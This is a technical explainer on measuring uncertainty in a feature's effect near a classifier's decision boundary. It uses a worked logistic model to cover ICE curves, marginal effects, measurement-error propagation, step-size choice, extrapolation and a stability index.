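# Measuring the uncertainty of a feature's effect near a classifier's decision boundary

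## Feature effects, decision boundaries and what "uncertainty" can mean

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into likely and unlikely payers, or patients into ill and healthy. Most classifiers now learn from labelled examples, and many output a probability before a class. A feature is an input such as income, age or a sensor reading, and its effect on that probability depends on where the case lies. A small change in a feature can reverse the decision near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, while a large change far from the boundary may move the probability by only a hundredth.

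In *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods*, Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on artificial data with two features and examined one point near the edge of a class. When they moved the second feature by up to 5% of its range, the predicted probability varied between about 0.1 and 0.9. The same proportional change in the first feature left the probability unchanged. They summarise such behaviour with indices, one of which they call "uncertainty". The name is ambiguous because it is used for at least five different quantities, and one can be small while another is large.

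### The classifier, the threshold and the boundary

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, splits a typical classifier into two functions. The first turns the features into a probability for each class, and the second turns those probabilities into a single label. With two classes, the second function can label an input positive if its probability of being positive exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the positive inputs but also mislabels more of the negative ones. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the probability equals the threshold.

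A model with two features, x1 and x2, is enough to work through the calculations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = 1 + 4·x1 + 3·x2

The logistic function turns z into p, the probability of the positive class. It is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that is steepest at z = 0, where p = 0.5. The case of interest is x1 = 0, x2 = 0, which gives z = 1 and p = 0.731, so with a threshold of 0.5 the label is positive. The boundary is the line 1 + 4·x1 + 3·x2 = 0. With x2 fixed at 0, lowering x1 to −0.25 puts the case on the boundary.

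The margin is the distance of the predicted probability from the threshold. It does not measure how far a feature has to move to reach the decision boundary. Here the margin is 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, which is close to the 0.25 by which x1 must fall only by coincidence. If the coefficient of x1 were 40 instead of 4, the margin would still be 0.231, but the boundary would lie at x1 = −0.025.

The boundary depends on the decision threshold as well as the trained model. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that people often derive the threshold empirically, which makes it a source of uncertainty. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 in the worked model would shift the crossing point from x1 = −0.25 to about −0.04.

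### Feature effects and ICE curves

A feature effect is the change in a model's prediction when one feature of a case changes by a stated amount. In the worked model, at the case (0, 0), raising x1 by 0.25 takes p from 0.731 to 0.881, an effect of +0.150. Lowering it by 0.25 takes p to 0.500, an effect of −0.231. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such differences with the other common measure, the derivative, which is the slope of the prediction at the case. Here the slope in x1 is 4·p·(1 − p), or 0.786.

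An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots one case's prediction against one feature, with all other features fixed, so it shows the effects of changing that feature by many different amounts. For the case (0, 0), the curve passes through 0.269 at x1 = −0.5, 0.500 at −0.25, 0.731 at 0, 0.881 at 0.25 and 0.953 at 0.5.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because averages can hide what a model does. They simulated data in which a feature steeply raised the outcome for half the cases and lowered it just as steeply for the other half. The average curve was nearly flat, which would suggest that the feature did not matter, but the individual curves showed both slopes.

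Drawing a single curve takes only the model, the case and a grid of values for the feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) lists the common grids: evenly spaced values, random draws, or quantiles of the observed values. The last two roughly preserve the feature's distribution, which helps avoid unrealistic values when the data contain outliers.

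### What the probability promises

If a model is calibrated, about 73% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.731 belong to the positive class. The shape of an ICE curve is not evidence of calibration. Duarte and colleagues show how calibration can fail even when training has gone well. A classifier learns the class frequencies of its training data, and people often train on equal numbers of both classes when one is rare in reality.

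Suppose the worked model came from such a balanced set, and only 10% of real cases are positive. If the features are distributed within each class as in the balanced set, then by Bayes' theorem the model's odds should be divided by nine. An analyst could not tell from the curve alone that this correction was needed. For the case (0, 0), it lowers the odds from 2.72 to 0.30 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.232, well under the threshold.

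Reliability is the wider notion: whether a prediction is correct, or its probability well calibrated, as judged against actual outcomes.

### Five quantities under one name

| Quantity | What varies | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over nearby inputs | The case's features, by an amount the analyst picks | How different would the prediction be for a slightly different case? |
| Measurement error | The gap between recorded and true feature values | Which predictions are compatible with the instrument's error? |
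| Explainer noise | Random draws inside the explanation method | Would a second run give the same explanation? |
| Model multiplicity | The trained model, among several of similar accuracy | Would another equally good model agree on this case? |
| Class overlap | The true class, among cases with identical features | How often do cases exactly like this one belong to the other class? |

Measurement error is a property of the data and differs from the spread over nearby inputs, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve changing the features and watching the output. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (2025) treats each recorded input as an unknown true value plus an error, and lets the class depend on the true value. A patient's age copied from a passport has practically no measurement error, but a doctor can still ask what the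 model would predict for someone five years older.

Explainer noise affects the explanation but not the prediction. Methods such as SHAP produce attributions, which assign each feature a share in a single prediction, and usually estimate them by random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that refuses a loan. Two runs of the same method, on the same model and applicant, produced lists of the three most important features with no feature in common. An ICE curve on a fixed grid has no such noise because it involves no random draws.

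Class overlap would remain even if the analyst removed every other uncertainty in the table. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define it as the variance of the outcome given the features. For two classes this variance is p·(1 − p), where p is the true probability. If the true probability at (0, 0) is 0.731, the variance is 0.197, and 27% of such cases are negative however well the analyst measures or models them. Only another feature could reduce this variance. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random to someone who knows nothing about the throw but would be predictable to someone who had measured every relevant physical quantity.

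The expression p·(1 − p) is the class overlap and, multiplied by 4, the slope in x1. In a calibrated logistic model, the two therefore rise and fall together and both peak at p = 0.5. This may be part of why people read a steep curve as a sign of doubt about the class. But the link depends on the logistic form and does not hold in general. In the artificial data of Ruiz-España and colleagues, every positive point lies inside a cross-shaped region and every negative point outside it, so the classes do not overlap, yet the model's probability changes by 0.8. Conversely, a model that gives every toss of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 is not sensitive to any feature, but the class overlap is as large as it can be with two classes.

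Much of the literature sorts uncertainty into only two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, which *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates with label noise and class overlap. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the process behind the data, and it should shrink with more training data. The meaning of "epistemic" is less settled. Gruber and colleagues use it for everything that is not aleatoric, and *Position* (2026) links defining it this way to a proliferation of competing interpretations.

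The two-way split is too coarse for work near a decision boundary. Bilson and colleagues give a finer list of what makes a prediction uncertain: errors in the training data, class overlap, the choice of model, its fitted parameters, and measurement error in the new case. The list rightly omits the spread over nearby inputs, since deliberately changing an input does not reflect ignorance about anything. It also rightly omits explainer noise, which is not doubt about the class.

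### When sensitivity becomes uncertainty

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes two branches of it. Local analysis looks at one location and treats the inputs as plain numbers. Global analysis varies the inputs together and treats them as random quantities with probability distributions. An ICE curve belongs to the local branch. The slope of 0.786 at (0, 0) is an exact property of the formula, and it becomes relevant to uncertainty only when someone states how far the recorded x1 may be from its true value.

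The standard rule for this step comes from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM (2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, sets it out in its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. For a single input it reads:

standard deviation of the output ≈ |slope| × standard deviation of the input

If the sensor that measures x1 has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction's standard deviation is 0.786 × 0.1, or about 0.08. With a sensor whose standard deviation is 0.01, it falls to about 0.008. The model, the case, the slope and the boundary are the same for both sensors, so none of them can be the uncertainty.

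When the errors in several inputs are independent, the squares of their contributions add up. The slope in x2 is 0.590, so an error of 0.1 in x2 contributes 0.059, and the two errors together give 0.098. The total rises to 0.138 if the errors always move together and falls to 0.020 if they always move in opposite directions.

People often know a limit on the error but not its standard deviation. The stability range, the interval around a case's observed feature value within which an analyst examines the effect, can be such a limit. Ruiz-España and colleagues suggest that its half-width could be a sensor's known measurement error. But an interval doesn't specify how probable the values within it are. The JCGM advises anyone who knows only the limits to treat all values between them as equally likely, which makes the standard deviation the half-width divided by √3. A range of ±0.1 then corresponds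 to an input standard deviation of 0.058 and an output standard deviation of 0.045. If 0.1 were the input standard deviation instead of the limit, both figures would be about 1.7 times as large.

Even if the 0.08 is correct, it covers only the second row of the table. Duarte and colleagues point out, for regression, that propagating input error through a model does not give the spread of real outcomes, which may exist even when the input is known almost perfectly. In the worked model, a perfect sensor would reduce the 0.08 to zero, but 27% of such cases would still be negative.

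### Where the linear rule fails

The rule replaces the curve with a straight line through the case. Duarte and colleagues restrict it to normally distributed input error and to models that are roughly linear over the region the error covers. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) identifies the same two dangers for neural networks: strong curvature and large input variance. The rows below show how much these matter in the worked model. In each row, x2 is known exactly and the error in x1 is normally distributed.

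| Case (x1, x2) | Input standard deviation | Linear rule | Actual standard deviation of p | Chance of crossing the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.6% |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.296 | 31% |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.6% |

For the small error, the rule is nearly exact. For the larger one, it overstates the spread by a third at (0, 0), because the line continues past 0 and 1 while the curve flattens out. At (1, 0), where p = 0.993, it understates the spread almost sixfold, so an analyst who relied on the slope would treat this case as safe. The slope there is close to zero, and the line does not reflect the steep part of the curve further down.

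The linear rule's accuracy near the boundary depends on how large the input error is compared with the width of the steep part of the curve. For a case exactly on the boundary, with an input standard deviation of 0.1, the rule gives an output standard deviation of 0.100, and the true value is 0.096. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) works out the two extremes for a logistic output centred on p = 0.5. As the input variance shrinks, the output variance approaches the linear result. As the input variance grows without limit, the curve behaves like a step and the output variance approaches 1/4, a standard deviation of 0.5. This is the largest standard deviation possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, but at (0, 0), with an input standard deviation of 1, the linear rule gives 0.79.

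Curvature also shifts the average prediction. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a draft amendment to the guide, corrects the estimate by adding half the second derivative times the input variance. At (0, 0) with an input standard deviation of 0.1, this lowers the estimate from 0.731 to 0.724. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives 0.549, while the true average is 0.648, so the correction also becomes inaccurate once the input error is large.

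The rule is useless for the predicted label. According to a supplement to the guide, also from JCGM (2008), the function must have a continuous derivative around the estimate. A label jumps at the boundary and is constant everywhere else, so its slope is zero for every case that is not exactly on the boundary, and the rule returns zero uncertainty. Models that use decision trees, such as the classifier of Ruiz-España and colleagues, have the same problem with the probability itself, because their predicted probabilities change in steps. For such cases, the supplement recommends the Monte Carlo method, which draws many inputs from the stated error distribution, runs the model on each, and summarises the outputs. Applying it to the labels would reproduce the last column of the table.

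### The order of work

The analyst first chooses which feature to change, by how much and in which direction, and whether to track the probability or the label. A stability range that is too narrow can miss a swing just outside it, while one that is too wide makes almost any case look unstable. The analyst then computes indices such as the stability index, which is one minus the gap between the highest and lowest probability on the ICE curve within that range.

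The analyst next splits the effect by direction. For the case (0, 0), decreasing x1 by 0.25 lowers the prediction by 0.231, while increasing it by the same amount raises the prediction by 0.150. Only the decrease reaches the boundary. The analyst then adds the errors that a single curve from a single model leaves out: measurement error in the other features, explainer noise if the analysis uses attributions, and model multiplicity.

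The test against actual outcomes comes last, and the earlier steps cannot replace it because none of them uses an outcome. If someone swapped the true classes of all the cases and left the trained model alone, every curve and index would stay the same, even though a model that had been right about most cases would now be wrong about most of them.

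## Choosing how far to move a feature and which output to watch

At the case (0, 0), the worked model has a slope of 0.786 in x1. For a step of 0.5 in either direction, this slope gives an expected change of 0.393 in the probability. Running the model at x1 = 0.5 and x1 = −0.5 gives changes of +0.222 and −0.462. The slope therefore overstates the increase by 77% and understates the decrease by 15%.

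### Slopes and finite steps

The two changes found by running the model are feature effects, which Scholbeck and colleagues call forward marginal effects:

FME = f(xj + h, other features) − f(xj, other features)

where f is the model's prediction, xj is the feature of interest and h is the chosen step, which can be negative. The result is exact for any model, and Scholbeck and colleagues recommend abandoning the derivative in its favour. Computing a derivative needs no step, they argue, but interpreting it does, because people read it as the change for one more unit. In the worked model, that reading would put the probability at 1.52 for x1 = 1, where the model gives 0.993.

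Like the linear rule for measurement error, the derivative is accurate enough when the step is very small, but the steps that matter near a decision boundary rarely are. Software often approximates the derivative by a centred difference, which divides the change in the output between x1 − h and x1 + h by 2h. With h = 0.5, this gives 0.342 per step, which matches neither the increase nor the decrease.

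A forward marginal effect uses only the two ends of the step, so it can miss changes in between. In the cross-shaped data of Ruiz-España and colleagues, a long step could move a negative case into one arm of the cross and out the other side. The effect would be close to zero even though the case had crossed the boundary twice. Computing the ICE curve at several values between the two ends would reveal this.

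### Why tree models need a finite step

A decision tree splits the feature space into regions with cuts such as "x1 below 0.1" and gives every case in a region the same prediction. Its ICE curve is a step function, so the derivative is zero for almost every case, even those very close to the boundary.

Random forests and boosted ensembles, which average or add up many trees, have the same problem. *On the reduction of negative-weight events in MC@NLO with Machine Learning techniques* (2026) explains that the combined prediction stays constant wherever no tree changes region and generally jumps where one does. Adding trees can make these constant regions narrower but doesn't remove them.

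*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the gradient of a tree is uninformative in a stricter sense. If a tree has a cut running exactly through the case, shifting that cut slightly can produce a tree with a zero gradient there and the same predictions on every sampled point. A zero gradient therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions on the data.

Suppose a tree imitates the worked model by rounding x1 to the nearest multiple of 0.2. Around the case (0, 0), its output is then constant for x1 between −0.1 and 0.1. Moving x1 by 0.05 in either direction has no effect, while moving it up or down by 0.2 changes the probability by +0.127 or −0.181, exactly as in the smooth model. As x1 falls past −0.3, the probability drops from 0.550 to 0.354. No value of x1 gives exactly 0.5, so the boundary is at x1 = −0.3, where the probability jumps past the threshold.

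A tiny step can give a badly wrong slope. A centred difference with h = 0.001 gives zero at (0, 0) but 63.5 at the edge x1 = 0.1, where the smooth model's slope is 0.635. With h = 0.2, the centred difference at (0, 0) is 0.771, close to the smooth model's slope. The step has to be long enough to cross some edges, so estimating a slope still requires choosing a step. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025), for example, uses centred differences with a chosen step to get probability gradients from a tree-based model.

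### How long the step should be

The question being asked often determines the step size. In an example from Scholbeck and colleagues, studying the effect of one extra kilogram of body weight requires a step of 1 if the data are in kilograms and 1,000 if they are in grams. If the question is whether a recording error could have changed the decision, the known measurement error is the natural choice. This step has the clearest meaning of all the options, but the error is unknown for many features and may be practically zero for some, such as the number of past loans.

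Without such an anchor, the analyst can take a scale from the spread of the data. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023), which describes software for forward marginal effects, suggests one unit as a default, or one standard deviation, a percentage of the interquartile range, or the mean or median absolute deviation. The standard deviation is familiar, but outliers inflate it. They hardly affect the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. Some researchers use much smaller steps. *An Improved Classification Method Using a New Generalized Base Belief Function* tests a classifier with random noise of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, calculated from the training data alone.

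Ruiz-España and colleagues move a numeric feature by 5% of its observed range in each direction. This rule needs only the feature's minimum and maximum, so an analyst can apply it to a new case without the training data. However, a single outlier can make the step much larger. In their study of Californian housing districts, the researchers first removed every district with a value in the lowest or highest 5% of any feature, which left 9,490 of 20,640. The range of average household size was then at most 2.46 people, so the step was at most 0.12. If one remaining district had averaged 100 people per household, the step would have been 4.9.

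The observed range also grows with sample size. For a normally distributed feature, it averages about 5.0 standard deviations in 100 cases and 6.5 in 1,000. A step of 5% of the range therefore grows from 0.25 to 0.32 standard deviations, even though the population and the model are the same.

The table compares several rules in the worked model. It assumes 1,000 training cases in which x1 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and x2 is always 0. The last column gives the share of such cases whose stability range includes the boundary, x1 = −0.25.

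| Rule | Half-width of range | Probabilities reached from (0, 0) | Boundary within range of (0, 0)? | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error of at most 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.646 to 0.802 | No | 14% |
| 5% of observed range | 0.16 | 0.587 to 0.839 | No | 23% |
| Half the interquartile range | 0.34 | 0.414 to 0.913 | Yes | 45% |
| One standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.269 to 0.953 | Yes | 62% |
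| Two standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.047 to 0.993 | Yes | 93% |

The first two rules miss a boundary that lies only half a standard deviation away. With the widest range, 93% of cases reach the boundary, so a warning gives almost no information about a particular case.

A narrow range can be appropriate. If the sensor cannot be wrong by more than 0.1, the true value of x1 cannot lie beyond the boundary, so sensor error cannot change the label. This does not mean that a slightly different person would get the same label. An analyst can rely less on a single width by repeating the calculation for several widths, or by reporting the smallest change that reverses the label, known as a counterfactual explanation. Here, that change is a decrease of just over 0.25.

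### Whole numbers, ranks and categories

For whole-number features, Ruiz-España and colleagues round the ends of the stability range and move the feature by at least 1. For binary features, they always try both values. Unordered categories have no built-in distances, so they rank the categories by how close the case lies, on the other features, to its nearest neighbours in each one. They then try the closest categories, at least three including the case's own. An expert could supply the order instead, for example by listing the nearest cities.

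The researchers tried every value of the ordinal and categorical features because there were so few. For one housing district, the stability index was 0.35 for income, which they had divided into five ranked groups, and 0.55 for the geographic quadrant. The four numeric features scored between 0.98 and 1.00.

These figures do not show that the prediction depends more on income than on house age, because the income index compares the poorest group with the richest, while the house age index covers about two years in each direction. If income had remained a number, the 5% rule would have moved it by at most 0.29 on a scale from 1.60 to 7.30. The score of 1.00 for the binary population feature is stronger evidence of stability than the 1.00 for average bedrooms, because population moved across its whole range and average bedrooms moved by only 5%.

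Limiting income to moves between neighbouring groups would make the comparison fairer, but each move would still cover a quarter of the scale, five times the numeric step. Moving every feature across its full range would treat them alike but would produce many implausible inputs. A simple precaution is to print the step next to each index and rank only features that moved by comparable amounts.

The starting point also matters for categorical features. A common statistical method compares the prediction for a reference category with the prediction for each other category, so both predictions can describe a case that never existed. Scholbeck and colleagues instead start from the case's actual category. Löwe and colleagues did this with a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Switching the 710 days without rain to rain lowered the predicted rentals by an average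 of 803 bicycles per day.

### Label, probability or log-odds

An analyst can watch the predicted label, the probability p, or the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal z in the worked model. The table shows the same moves on all three scales, with x2 = 0 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Move in x1 | Label | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −0.24 | Same | −0.221 | −0.96 |
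| −0.24 to −0.26 | Flips | −0.020 | −0.08 |
| 1 to 0.5 | Same | −0.041 | −2 |
| 0 to −0.5 | Flips | −0.462 | −2 |

The label shows whether the decision would change, but not how close the case has come to the boundary. It stays the same after the first move, which uses up nearly the whole margin, and changes after the second, which shifts the probability by only 0.02.

In a logistic model, the log-odds are linear in each feature, so a step of −0.5 in x1 lowers them by 2 however close the case is to the boundary. Only the level of the log-odds indicates how close the case is, because with a probability threshold of 0.5 the label flips where the log-odds cross zero.

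The probability is most sensitive to changes in log-odds near 0.5, so further away it can change little even when a lot of evidence is lost. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When two clues support the same answer, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. A second loss of the same size would lower the probability to 0.750. In one of Delaunay's tests, a model gave a 0.987 probability that a patient with stroke symptoms needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this by less than 0.01, and "glasses" ranked among the five most influential words.

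Log-odds are not the better scale in general. Delaunay also ran KernelSHAP, a method that estimates attributions, on both scales, and log-odds brought no consistent benefit on natural text. They were worse for finding clues that count only in combination, but when probabilities were close to 0 or 1, they were better for finding clues that can replace each other.

Log-odds are also infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Delaunay clipped probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. With that limit, a fall in probability from 1 to 0.99 changes the log-odds by 4.6, but with a limit of 0.001 it changes them by 2.3. Delaunay's word rankings were the same with either limit, but an index based on the size of the change would depend on the limit chosen.

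The choice of scale can reverse which of two effects is larger. From (0, 0), raising x1 by 0.5 adds 2 to the log-odds, while lowering x2 by 0.5 subtracts 1.5. The corresponding changes in probability are +0.222 and −0.354, so x2 has the larger effect on that scale. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in text-generating models. The ranking of input words by influence depended on whether influence was measured on the chosen output word's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of that probability, and the three rankings correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62.

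Probability is a sensible default near the boundary, and the indices of Ruiz-España and colleagues assume an output between 0 and 1. Recording label flips as well shows whether a change in probability also changes the decision. Log-odds are most useful for cases with probabilities close to 0 or 1, where they can show that a prediction has lost much of its support even though its probability has barely changed.

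### Steps beyond the data

A step can move a case to where the model had little or no training data. Scholbeck and colleagues drew a feature's values evenly from −5 to 5, made the target the feature's square plus noise, and trained a random forest. They then computed the effect of a step of 1 for every case. The step moved all cases with values above 4 outside the training range, where the effects became irregular.

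Moving the feature from 4.5 to 5.5 has a true effect of 5.5² − 4.5² = 10. A forest underestimates this effect because it repeats the prediction of its outermost region for any value beyond its last cut. That prediction is about 25 here, so the computed effect is only about 5. A stability index can wrongly count this flat stretch as stability. A logistic model has the opposite fault, because its predictions become more confident as the inputs move beyond the data. The worked model gives a probability of 0.999998 at x1 = 3, which is six standard deviations above the mean assumed earlier.

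Ruiz-España and colleagues limit their grid to the range between each feature's smallest and largest observed values. They acknowledge that the grid can still produce unrealistic observations, especially when features are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) criticises importance measures that replace one feature's values without regard to the others. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues mention results such as retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

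Basing the step on measurement error does not always prevent this. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives an example from atmospheric spectra. A very high value at 4.3 micrometres may lie within the instrument's uncertainty, but it occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where the values at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres would also be high.

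In the worked model, suppose that x1 and x2 each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that their correlation is 0.95. Among cases with x2 = 0, the standard deviation of x1 is only 0.5 × √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.156. A step of 0.5 is one standard deviation across all cases but 3.2 standard deviations among these, and fewer than 2 in 1,000 of them lie that far from their mean. *LUCID* (2026) shows the same narrowing of spread in simulated data with correlated features.

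Löwe and colleagues check for extrapolation with an envelope, which excludes a case if any feature leaves its observed range. Raising the temperature by 5 °C excluded 48 of 731 days, and lowering the humidity by 10 percentage points excluded one. Making both changes and lowering the wind speed by 5 miles per hour excluded 117. The envelope is easy to compute but ignores correlation between features. In the correlated version of the worked model, (0.5, 0) would pass because each value is ordinary on its own.

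A stricter test, which Scholbeck and colleagues take from earlier work by Hooker, compares the density P of the data at a point with the density U of points spread evenly over the observed ranges:

R = U / (U + P)

An R above 0.5 signals extrapolation. For the correlated data, where both features have an observed range of 3.24, R is 0.89 at (0.5, 0) and 0.14 at the boundary point (−0.25, 0). The boundary point is therefore among realistic cases, but the far end of a one-standard-deviation step is not. In practice nobody knows P. An analyst can instead train a second classifier to tell real cases from evenly scattered ones, but this works poorly with many features.

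If the original case already lies outside the data, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest excluding it. If only the changed case lies outside, the analyst can exclude it or shorten the step until it falls within the data. Exclusion is tolerable when averaging over many cases, though it makes the average less precise and changes the group it describes. If the analysis concerns a single applicant, exclusion leaves no estimate. Shortening the step still gives an estimate, but for a smaller change in the feature, and cases with different steps are no longer directly comparable.

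The third remedy is to draw new values of the feature from its conditional distribution, that is, from the values it takes among cases whose other features are similar. In the correlated example with x2 fixed at 0, 31% of the drawn values fall on the negative side of the boundary if x1 varies freely, compared with about 5% if x1 varies as it does among real cases with x2 = 0.

Estimating the conditional distribution requires an additional model. *xplainfi* (2026) describes a fast method for numeric features, which assumes a joint normal distribution, and a slower one, based on random forests, that also handles categories. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and convert the result back. In their example with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed within the cloud of real ones, but some fell outside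 when the conversion was omitted. All these methods introduce random draws and modelling errors that the original ICE curve did not have.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared free sampling with conditional sampling, drawing the conditional values from each case's nearest neighbours. The two methods' feature rankings agreed moderately on the California housing data, with a Kendall correlation of 0.47 to 0.58 (1 means identical order), and more closely on medical insurance data, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.82. Oh recommends reporting both results when features are strongly correlated, because free sampling describes how the model responds to a change and conditional sampling describes effects among realistic cases.

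The choice between varying a feature freely and keeping it within its conditional distribution given the others can depend on what causes the change. A faulty sensor can change one reading without changing the others, so the model would receive the unrealistic combination, and free variation is the right test. An analyst who wants to know how the model would treat a similar person should stay within the conditional distribution.

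## Summarising one feature's effect as a stability index

The stability index condenses an ICE curve into one number:

stability index = 1 − (highest probability − lowest probability)

The highest and lowest probabilities both come from the part of the curve inside the stability range. At the case (0, 0) in the worked model, moving x1 by up to 0.5 in either direction gives probabilities from 0.269 to 0.953, so the index is 1 − (0.953 − 0.269) = 0.316. An index of 1 means the predicted probability is the same throughout the range, while an index near 0 means it covers almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

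### Computing the index

Ruiz-España and colleagues store each feature's smallest and largest values during training and build a grid of evenly spaced values between them. To examine a case, they compute the ICE curve on this grid and apply the formula to the part of the curve inside the stability range. The grid contains no actual records, so a hospital could use it without exposing combinations of values that might identify a patient.

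A grid over the whole feature can be too coarse for a narrow range. If x1 ran from −1.62 to 1.62 in training and the grid has 20 values, the outermost grid values within 0.5 of the case are −0.43 and 0.43, which give an index of 0.39 instead of 0.32. A range covering only 5% of the observed values in each direction would contain just two grid values. A coarse grid can only make a case look more stable than it is, because it can miss the curve's highest or lowest point but cannot go beyond it. Adding the two ends of the range to the grid solves the problem for the worked model, whose curve only rises. A curve that rises and falls also needs closely spaced values in between.

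For a tree model, the index changes in jumps as the range widens. In the version of the worked model that rounds x1 to the nearest multiple of 0.2, increasing the half-width from 0.29 to 0.31 lowers the index from 0.69 to 0.42, because the wider range includes another edge on each side. The same change lowers the smooth model's index only from 0.56 to 0.54. A tree model's index is therefore worth computing at two or three neighbouring widths.

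### Results on artificial and housing data

Ruiz-España and colleagues tried the index on classifiers trained with XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees. They made two artificial data sets of 400 points each, including the cross-shaped set with features F1 and F2. They also split the districts in the Californian housing data into two classes at the median house value. They trained each model on 70% of its data and tested it on the rest.

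They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It was 100% for the cross-shaped data. For the housing data, it was 96.8% with the original features and 87.6% after they grouped some of them into categories. The table gives one-feature results for two points in the cross-shaped data and one housing district.

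| Case | Feature | Observed value | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP0 | F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TP0 | F2 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| TP2 | F1 | −0.87 | 1.00 |
| TP2 | F2 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Housing district | Average bedrooms | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Housing district | Income group (0 to 4) | 2 | 0.35 |

TP2 lies among many negative points, far from the boundary, and neither feature affects its prediction. TP0 is the point near the edge of the cross, and its probability swung between about 0.1 and 0.9. Its index of 0.06 implies a gap of 0.94, somewhat larger than that range.

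The swing at TP0 comes from increasing F2, which moves the point towards an edge of the cross and into an area with few training points, where the model predicts the wrong class. This error did not show up on the test set, since the model ranked every positive test point above every negative one. Decreasing F2 also moves the point towards an edge, but there are many positive training points on that side, and the probability falls only slightly.

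A low index does not always mean that the model is wrong. The classes in the cross do not overlap, so a perfect classifier would give every point a probability of 0 or 1. Its index would be 0 for any case whose stability range includes an edge of the cross, and 1 for all others. The researchers could tell that the model was wrong near TP0 only because they had drawn the cross themselves.

The income result can be misread in a similar way. A good model of house values should react strongly to a move from the poorest income group to the richest. The change of about 65 percentage points therefore does not by itself show that predictions are unreliable, although Ruiz-España and colleagues present it as an example of how local sensitivity can make them so.

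Even a numeric feature's range can be shorter than it appears. The district's median house age is 51 years, and no district left in the data exceeds 52. If the grid stops at the largest observed value, house age can rise by one year but fall by two. The index of 0.98 for house age therefore covers a shorter range than the same index would for a district in the middle of the data.

### When the index settles the class

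A curve that runs from 0.55 to 0.95 has an index of 0.60 and never crosses a threshold of 0.5, while one that runs from 0.45 to 0.55 has an index of 0.90 and does cross it. Sorting cases by the index would rank the second as much more stable, even though it is the only one of the two whose predicted class can change.

The index is still sometimes enough to rule out a change of class. The case's own probability lies on the curve, so no other probability in the range can differ from it by more than the gap between the highest and lowest. If that gap is smaller than the margin, the class cannot change. The margin at (0, 0) is 0.231, so any index above 0.769 rules out a change. For a half-width of 0.1, the index is 0.84, so the class stays the same.

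An index below 0.5 proves that the class changes somewhere in the range, because a curve that stays on one side of 0.5 covers at most half the probability scale. This applies to F2 at TP0 and to the housing district's income group. With a threshold of 0.7, only an index below 0.3 would prove a change, because a curve could stay below the threshold and still cover 0.7 of the scale.

Between these limits, the index can't show whether the predicted class changes. The same housing district scores 0.55 for its geographic quadrant, and its probabilities range from just above 0.4 to nearly 0.9, so the class does change. Reporting the highest and lowest probabilities next to the index would show whether the class changes for any given threshold, without extra computation.

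### Distance to the flip and flipped share

The index also omits the distance to the flip, which is the smallest change in the feature that reverses the predicted class. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "boundary value". The paper's method predicts directly from stored records instead of a fitted model, but the measure applies to any classifier. In the worked model, the distance is 0.25 for x1 and 0.33 for x2, both downwards.

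To find this distance, an analyst can raise and lower the feature from the case's value in small steps until the class changes. Repeatedly halving the interval between the last value that kept the class and the first that changed it then locates the flip as precisely as needed. Skipping the small steps and halving the interval between the case's value and the end of the range is faster, but it can miss the nearest flip if the curve crosses the threshold several times. If the class never changes, the analyst should report how far the search went, since a flip may lie just beyond.

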